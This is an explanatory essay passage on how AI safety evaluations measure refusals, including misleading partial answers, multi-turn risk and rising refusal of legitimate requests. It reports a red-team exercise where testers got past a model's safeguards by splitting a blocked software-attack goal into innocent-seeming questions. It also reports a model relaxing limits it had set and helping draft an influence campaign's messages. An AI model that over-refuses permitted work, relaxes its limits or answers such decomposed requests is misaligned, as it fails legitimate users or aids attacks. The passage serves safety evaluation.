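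Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests on the API, but the difference between this and Astra's 91.5% does not show that Astra is less safe. OpenAI's requests were adversarial and all about cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's were plainly harmful requests on many subjects. The companies also apply different policies, so one may accept a general explanation that the other counts as harmful. Scores from the same company can also be hard to compare over time, and OpenAI warns against comparing Astra's with those in earlier system cards.

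Comparisons within one test are more informative, and they don't always show both helpfulness and acceptability improving. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

### When partial answers mislead or add up

A partial answer can mislead a user who thinks it is complete. Suppose a carer asks which painkillers are safe with a patient's other medicines, and the system leaves out the doses because someone could use them to plan an overdose. If the reply doesn't mention the omission, the carer may assume that the usual dose is safe. After a bare refusal, the carer might have asked a pharmacist, which would have been better.

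The obvious solution is for the reply to say that it leaves out doses and who can provide them, as GPT-5's reply about the firework did. OpenAI's reward partly encourages this openness, because transparent refusals count towards helpfulness. But on the 1–4 evaluation scale, a partial answer can get a 3 whether or not it mentions what is missing.

Training models to avoid needless caveats could make users less likely to notice that an answer is incomplete, if the grader mistakes a useful warning that something is missing for a lecture. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers judged safety and helpfulness, not whether a user would notice the omission. Researchers could test this directly by asking people what they think a partial answer has left out.

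Replies that are each acceptable can also be dangerous in combination. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to help attack software with known flaws. Requests that stated the goal were blocked, so the testers split the work into defensive or educational questions that Anthropic's policy allows. They reported ten such attempts. Four produced a working attack, but only with the help of a weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results on their own.

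A model also has more chances to give an unacceptable reply in a long conversation. If the chance were 2% at each turn, independent of the other turns, 33% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one such reply. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

Judging the conversation as a whole is a better response to these problems than returning to refusal training. A model that decides by how suspicious a request sounds is even easier to defeat with innocent-sounding questions, as o3's full answer about the firework shows. Anthropic's new test of influence operations judges 160 whole simulated conversations in which the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually, and it counts partial help towards a harmful result as a failure. In one such failure, Fable 5.1 helped write a campaign's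 messages but refused to plan the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent.

Judging each conversation separately is still not enough when a user spreads the questions over several. OpenAI has tested Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, but such safeguards cannot detect what the user asks another company's model.
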